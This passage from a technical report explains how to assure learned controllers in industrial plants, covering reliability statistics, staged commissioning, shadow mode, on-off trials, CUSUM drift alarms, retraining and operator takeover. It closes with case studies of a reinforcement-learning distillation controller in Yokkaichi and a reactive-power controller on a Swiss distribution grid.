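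The bound can never fall below the expert's original 0.0005, however many demands the system then handles without failure, unless the expert also gives some probability to the system having no faults. Bishop and colleagues think experts could defend such a belief for a system with simple functions, a simple design and some formal verification. A device that clips commands to a fixed range might qualify. A neural network that predicts traffic is always wrong to some extent, so claiming that it has no faults would make little sense.

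Salako and Zhao extend the method to an assessor who doubts that the tests are independent. In their examples, the assessor sees a 5 per cent chance that the results are positively correlated. As failure-free tests accumulate, the conservative confidence in a target of one in 10,000 at first rises almost as it would if the tests were independent, then peaks and falls towards zero.

A perfect test record can reduce confidence in a system, as a simplified example shows. Suppose an assessor thinks a system is 95 per cent likely to be good, failing on one in 10,000 demands, and 5 per cent likely to be bad, with failures the test cannot reveal. After 5,000 demands with no observed failures, the system is still 92 per cent likely to be good. After 50,000, a good system should have failed about five times, and its chance of having no failures is below 1 per cent. The assessor should now be 89 per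 cent sure that the system is bad and the test is missing its failures.

A suspiciously clean record is therefore a reason to check the monitoring. Engineers can insert known faults and see whether the monitoring detects them, which also gives an estimate of the share q above. The decline in Salako and Zhao's examples depends on assuming that the system cannot be faultless. Their preliminary results suggest that independent and dependent tests lead to much more similar conclusions if the assessor allows for the possibility that it is.

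### Good averages and rare hazards

Owners usually measure averages, such as energy use or travel time, which depend almost entirely on ordinary conditions. Suppose a learned controller cuts a server hall's cooling bill by 20 per cent but lets the hall overheat for an hour once every five years. That hour lowers the share of time within the limit by 0.002 percentage points. A six-month trial has a 90 per cent chance of missing it, in which case the measured saving would be the same as for a controller without the fault. Another thousand ordinary days would give a more precise figure for the saving, but they would not reveal a fault that occurs only when a chiller fails in a heatwave.

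In mechanical engineering, good performance under moderate stress can be evidence of good performance under mild stress. For example, a beam that carries forty tonnes will carry thirty-nine. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this reasoning doesn't hold for software, because failures come from particular combinations of events, which may not look stressful. A learned controller's performance at 30 and 34 °C is some evidence of how it will perform at 32 °C, but it doesn't cover 32 °C with one pump off and a sensor frozen.

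An assessor learns more by counting the situations in which the hazard could arise. Zhang and colleagues identified 546 episodes of unexpected congestion between 1 January and 20 June 2024, although the controller did not set the signs before 8 March. If the controller had handled all 546 correctly, the assessor could claim with 95 per cent confidence that it fails in fewer than one episode in 182. This bound is much weaker than one in 11 million decisions, but it applies to the moments when a wrong speed limit could contribute to a crash.

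### Where measured performance is enough

Measured performance can be enough evidence on its own if the worst outcome is tolerable. For example, if independent equipment keeps a hall safe, its owner can find out whether a controller saves energy by running a fair comparison over enough weeks, without proving anything about the neural network.

Measured performance can also be enough to prove a modest target, and good design can make a modest target sufficient. Suppose a server hall has a separate high-temperature cut-out. Three months without a trip show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the cut-out is needed less than once a month. About 3,000 successful tests show, with the same confidence, that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Together, these results show with at least 90 per cent confidence that the hall will overheat less than once in 83 years. Showing this from the hall's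 own record, at 95 per cent confidence, would take about 250 years without overheating.

The calculation holds only if the cut-out is no more likely to fail when the controller makes an error than at other times. Regular tests also have to continue, because the first 3,000 provide little evidence about wear. Littlewood and Strigini recommend this kind of design, in which no single piece of software has to be extremely reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines of the time, under which a safety case could never assume that critical software fails on fewer than one in 10,000 demands.

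Tests on real equipment also find errors that proofs miss, because a proof covers only what its authors put into the model. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a moderately critical application whose developer had deliberately tried to avoid any dependence on satellite navigation signals and assured the assessors that there was none. The assessors deliberately created a rare condition by switching on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. Years of ordinary operation would not have revealed the dependence either, since the signals are nearly always there.

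Finally, operation can confirm a case that engineers have already made on other grounds. In the early 1990s, the software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England was supposed to fail on no more than one in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop and colleagues, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second line of protection. The regulators accepted the revised figure based on the quality of the development process and extensive analysis of the program. After they licensed the reactor, engineers ran many statistically representative tests on the software, and these supported one in 1,000 with high confidence. Supporting the original figure at 99 per cent confidence would have taken about 46,000 failure-free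 demands, ten times as many as the revised figure required.

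## Commissioning the controller, watching it in service and changing the model

An operating record is evidence only about the version of the controller that was running and the conditions it ran under. The owner can build a record at low risk by connecting the controller in stages. After that, staff have to keep checking that the model still matches the plant.

### Four stages of release

The controller gets more authority at each stage, and the engineer decides in advance what has to happen before it moves to the next one. This table gives illustrative criteria for a server hall whose new controller chooses a chilled-water temperature every five minutes.

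| Stage | Who sets the temperature | Enter when | Leave when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The old controller, while a computer records what the new one would have chosen | Proofs and hardware tests are complete | Four weeks pass without a late or missing output, and engineers can explain every proposal the safety filter would have blocked |
| Advice | Operators, who enter the proposals they accept | Operators understand the proposals and may refuse any of them | The hall has responded to 500 accepted changes within the error bound used in the design |
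| Closed loop in a narrow band | The new controller, within 0.5 °C of the usual setting | Every shift has practised taking over, and the fallback controller and cut-out have passed a live test | On-off trials show a benefit, and the cut-out has not tripped |
| Full operating envelope | The new controller, within limits that engineers widen one step at a time | The hall has run near each new limit under supervision | An alarm that nobody can explain sends the controller back to the narrow band |

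The criteria should cover conditions and events as well as time. Four mild weeks provide no evidence of how a controller will perform in a heatwave, so engineers should keep one that passes in March out of the hottest part of its operating envelope until they have watched it on hot days.

### What shadow mode cannot show

Shadow mode runs the controller on live data without applying its outputs. It is good at revealing practical faults, such as a forecast that arrives late every Monday, but it cannot show how the plant would respond to the new controller, because the plant never receives the controller's commands.

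A sound controller can therefore look bad. Suppose the old controller leaves the hall half a degree above the new controller's target. The new one proposes 5 points of extra fan speed, measures no improvement, and proposes another 5. After an hour, its proposals add up to 60 extra points. Engineers can prevent this by resetting the new controller to the applied setting before each decision, but then they record only first moves, never a whole sequence.

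A dangerous controller can also look good in shadow mode. The wrong model fitted earlier to routine feedback records predicted them perfectly, but a controller based on it made deviations grow. Because the old controller keeps the deviations small in shadow mode, the new one's proposals stay moderate and its model's predictions stay accurate, so even months of testing would not reveal the fault.

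Running the controller for a few minutes with its commands held to a narrow band would reveal the model's errors. If a separate device limits the command to between −0.5 and 0.5, the deviation swings by about 0.13 each way instead of growing without limit, and the model's errors become larger than the noise.

In the advice stage the plant does respond, but operators tend to accept proposals that resemble what they already do, so the unusual proposals, about which least is known, remain untested. Engineers should therefore record each refusal and the reason for it.

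### On-off trials

Once the new controller is operating the system, the owner can measure its benefit by alternating between it and the old one, so that both run in similar weather and under similar loads. Many trials provide weaker evidence. Su and colleagues describe tests of DeepThermal, a learned combustion controller, at coal-fired power stations in China. Each test lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and efficiency rose by at most 0.52 per cent from its starting value. A change in the coal could produce a rise that small, and switching back to the old control would have helped to rule this out.

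Alternating between controllers introduces its own bias, called carry-over, when one period affects the next. Suppose either controller would use 2,000 kilowatt-hours a day if it ran every day, but the new one lets a chilled-water tank warm up during its day and the old one has to cool it again. If the cooling takes 200 kilowatt-hours, the measured use is 1,800 for the new controller and 2,200 for the old, an apparent saving of 18 per cent.

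Carry-over can also make a real saving look smaller. Suppose the new controller cuts power use by 10 kilowatts, but after each switch the power approaches its new level with a time constant of six hours. Switching every day then gives a measured difference of only 5.2 kilowatts, while switching every week gives 9.3.

Engineers can reduce the bias by using longer periods, discarding the first hours of each one, and correcting for the energy stored in the tank at each switch. They should also pair the periods and randomise the order within each pair, so that the new controller doesn't always run on Mondays. If daily energy use varies by 5 per cent for other reasons, the saving estimated from 14 pairs of days has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. On a motorway, the habits drivers learned from the signs may last for weeks, and no practical gap between periods would remove that effect.

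### What to monitor in service

Feedback can hide a bad model, as it did in Google's cooling trial, so operators need to watch the following measurements as well as the quantity that the controller regulates.

| Measurement | What a change can mean |
|---|---|
| Prediction residuals | The plant, a sensor or the weather has moved away from what the model assumes |
| Safety filter interventions | More of them mean the controller is pressing against its limits, and none at all may mean the filter has stopped working |
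| Time near limits | The margin is shrinking, and the cut-out will have to act more often |
| Sensor health | A frozen or missing reading can make a bad state look normal |
| Actuator response | A valve or inverter is not carrying out its commands |
| Fallback readiness | A standby chiller fails to start, or the backup controller has outdated settings |

Alarms help only if staff are available to respond. In *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024) describe the experience of PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 US states. During the pandemic, weekday peak demand fell by an average of 10.4 per cent between March and May 2020, so relationships that models had learned from earlier years no longer held. Walter and colleagues add that a model's performance often declines gradually, which makes it hard to decide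 when to retrain it or switch to a backup. PJM had no dedicated staff to evaluate and maintain one forecasting model, so it gave the model up even though it had tested well. Each alarm therefore needs a named person, an action and a deadline before the controller goes into service.

### A cumulative-sum alarm

A small, lasting shift in the residuals is hard to see in any single reading. A cumulative-sum alarm, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence. Let z(k) be the residual at sample k, minus its normal average and divided by its normal standard deviation. The computer keeps two sums that start at zero:

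A(k) = max(0, A(k−1) + z(k) − 0.5)

B(k) = max(0, B(k−1) − z(k) − 0.5)

It raises an alarm when either sum exceeds 5. The 0.5 is the slack, which pulls both sums back towards zero while the residuals are normal. If the residuals shift upwards by one standard deviation, A grows by an average of 0.5 per sample and reaches the threshold after about ten samples.

If the residuals are independent and normally distributed, this alarm goes off falsely about once every 465 samples. With a sample every five minutes, that is once every 39 hours. A plant that monitors 20 such residuals would have about 12 false alarms a day. Raising the threshold to 8 makes false alarms much rarer and delays detection by only half an hour.

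| Residuals | Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5 | 465 samples (39 hours) | 10 samples (52 minutes) |
| Independent | 8 | About 9,600 samples (33 days) | 16 samples (82 minutes) |
| Each value lasts half an hour | 5 | About 26 samples (2 hours) | About 12 samples (1 hour) |
| Half-hour averages of the same data | 5 | 465 averages (10 days) | 10 averages (5 hours) |

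Five-minute residuals are rarely independent, because a passing cloud or a large computing job affects several in a row. The third line of the table shows a simple case, in which each value repeats six times before an independent one replaces it. Six equal values of z add 6(z − 0.5) to the sum, so a single half-hour that is 1.33 standard deviations from normal is enough to raise the alarm. Nearly one half-hour in five is that far from normal by chance, so false alarms come about every two hours instead of every 39 hours.

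Averaging the residuals over each half-hour makes the calculation valid again but slows detection. Real correlations usually fade gradually, so the engineer should also run the alarm on several months of good records and count how often it sounds. After that, the normal average and standard deviation should stay fixed, because software that keeps updating them will treat a slow drift as normal and never raise the alarm.

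An alarm does not identify the cause of a problem, so staff should check the sensor, the actuator and the equipment before concluding that the model is at fault. Retraining the model on readings from a failing thermometer would build the thermometer's errors into the new version.

### Retraining as a change to the control system

Retraining the model can change the controller's actions in any situation, even if the surrounding program stays the same. The owner should therefore treat retraining like any other change to the plant's control system, with a reason, a review, tests and a way to restore the previous model. Collecting new data for retraining also requires deliberate test signals, because records made while the controller is running are also routine feedback records.

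| Existing evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Tests of command limits, cut-out and fallback controller | Still valid if the new model cannot alter them, but engineers must check how often it will call on them |
| Proofs about the neural network | Repeat |
| Error bounds, stability margins and closed-loop proofs | Recalculate for the new model |
| Recordings of how the plant responds | Still useful for testing, if the plant is unchanged |
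| Failure-free hours | Belong to the old model |
| Measured savings | Repeat the on-off trial before claiming them for the new model |
| Takeover drills | Still useful if the displays and the controller's behaviour are similar |

Replaying old records can shorten the review. Engineers feed a year of recorded inputs to both models and examine only the decisions that differ noticeably. If 1 per cent of the year's 105,120 five-minute decisions do, they have about 1,050 to examine. This comparison has the same weakness as shadow mode, so the new model should still begin in the narrow band.

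To be able to roll back, the owner has to keep the old model's parameters, input scaling, software libraries and filter settings as one package, and staff should practise restoring it. If the plant itself has changed, for example because someone replaced a pump, the old model may be as wrong as the new one. The plant then has to switch to its fallback controller.

### Taking over from the controller

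Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, list what a new tool needs before control-room staff will accept it, including a way for users to take manual control when it malfunctions. They also describe important tasks so rare that an operator may never perform one in a career but must still be able to. Automation makes this problem worse by turning routine tasks into rare ones.

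Simulator sessions and planned periods of manual or conventional control can help operators stay in practice. Continuing the on-off trial at a low rate, perhaps one day a month, provides some of this practice and also shows whether the benefit has lasted. The engineer should time the drills. In the server hall described earlier, the operator had 16 minutes between the alarm and the temperature limit, so a takeover that takes 12 minutes must begin within 4 minutes of the alarm.

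The old controller must start from the current valve positions, because jumping back to last week's settings could cause the disturbance the operator wants to prevent. Operators also need permission to stop the controller on their own judgement.

### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

Since 2022, a policy trained by reinforcement learning has operated two valves on a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The plant belonged to JSR and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa, an automation company, supplied the controller. The published accounts come from Yokogawa, the plant's owners, or coverage that Yokogawa sponsored.

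Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* is the newest of these accounts and reports a talk by an ENEOS manager at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference. Operators used to adjust the valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. The companies chose this task because conventional controllers had not managed it, and they left alone the loops that already worked well.

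The policy learned on a simulator of the plant. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers then checked what it would have done during past problems and ran it on live data, while experienced operators judged its instructions. Control Global reports that for the next six months, operators entered the valve settings they accepted by hand. At one decision every 15 minutes, that is about 17,500 in total. Operators had time to think about each one, so the policy was really advisory at this stage. None of the accounts says how many settings the operators refused, which would have been useful evidence.

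In closed loop, the policy controlled the valves directly, within rule-based limits. The plant's alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown systems stayed in service, and operators could return to conventional control at any time.

The first closed-loop run lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The companies report that all the product met its specification and that nobody had to take over. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the run to ask if they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The absence of takeovers is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, since operators who ask permission may leave the controller running against their own judgement.

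Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the controller after almost a year of testing, during which the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C. It claimed a 40 per cent reduction in steam use. According to a footnote, the comparison is with the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level under manual control, so the figure does not apply to the plant as a whole. The companies do not report an on-off trial. Weather is unlikely to explain a reduction that large over a whole year, but changes in feedstock or production could account for part of it.

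By 2026 the controller had run for more than four years without problems related to the model, according to the ENEOS manager. If one version had run for all of that time and staff had noticed every dangerous failure, about 35,000 hours without one would support a dangerous failure rate below one in 11,700 hours, with 95 per cent confidence. The first 840 hours alone support only a rate below one in 280 hours.

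It is unclear whether one version ran throughout. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa says that the same model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. In the later customer story, it says that a new version with higher stability started in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns, but an assessor would need the dates of every version before counting any hours. The staff were also building another model to hold the level within about 2 per cent of its target instead of 5, and planned to return to the current model if the new one failed.

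### Reactive power in a Swiss distribution grid

The power-network case uses an approximate model that is simpler than a neural network. AEW Energie operates a distribution grid that supplies 100,000 people in northern Switzerland. Since December 2022, a controller from ETH Zurich has adjusted 16 solar inverters at one site on this grid. *Deployment of an Online Feedback Optimization Controller for Reactive Power Flow Optimization* (Ortmann, Rubin and colleagues, 2023) describes the installation and its first months. The team includes two AEW employees, so this account also comes from the people responsible for the system.

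The controller manages reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the connected equipment. This power does no net work but affects the voltage. AEW pays a penalty or earns a small reward, depending on the direction of the flow at its connection to the higher-voltage grid. Once a minute, the controller reads the flow and the voltages at three points, then adjusts the inverters' settings slightly in the direction that should lower the cost.

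The controller only needs to know the voltage's sensitivity, meaning how much the voltage changes when a setting changes, and does not need to predict the voltage itself. In *Experimental Validation of Feedback Optimization in Power Distribution Grids* (2019), Ortmann, Hauswirth and colleagues calculated the sensitivity from a grid model and kept it constant, although the true value varies with the load. This installation therefore did not use a learned model of the sensitivity, but they note that engineers can obtain it from data.

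The controller can only choose among nine settings for inverters with a combined rating of 800 kilovolt-amperes. If it receives no measurements for five minutes, it commands the inverters to stop supplying or absorbing reactive power. The inverters also stop doing so on their own if they no longer receive its commands. Staff can disable the controller or choose the settings themselves.

Live operation revealed two faults outside the model. At low output, the inverters sometimes pushed reactive power in the opposite direction to the one commanded, because older standards required them to follow such commands only above 5 per cent of their rated power. Commands also took about four minutes to have an effect. With that delay, a controller that commands a correction of a fixed share of the deviation every minute becomes unstable when the share reaches about 35 per cent. If the response is immediate,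 the limit is 200 per cent.

Because of the delay, a voltage violation could last four minutes, whereas the standard that Ortmann and colleagues cite allows one minute. They recommend that future installations update at intervals of less than 10 seconds.

Dörfler and Bolognani, who helped to develop the controller, say in their December 2025 slides, *Online Feedback Optimization for Power Systems Operation*, that it runs around the clock and makes money, but they do not say how much. The Swiss Federal Office of Energy's *Winners of the 2024 Watt d'Or awards* (2024) credits the algorithm with increasing the capacity of AEW's grid by up to 10 per cent without new lines. The 2023 field results do not demonstrate this increase. The grid had no voltage violations for the controller to correct, so the researchers could not evaluate its voltage support. The similar figure of 9 per cent in their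 paper comes from a separate analysis.

If AEW comes to rely on the controller for extra capacity, it will need a different fallback. Turning off the reactive power is harmless while the voltage is acceptable without it. Once the grid carries more power than it could without the controller's support, turning it off could cause the voltage violation that the fallback is supposed to prevent.
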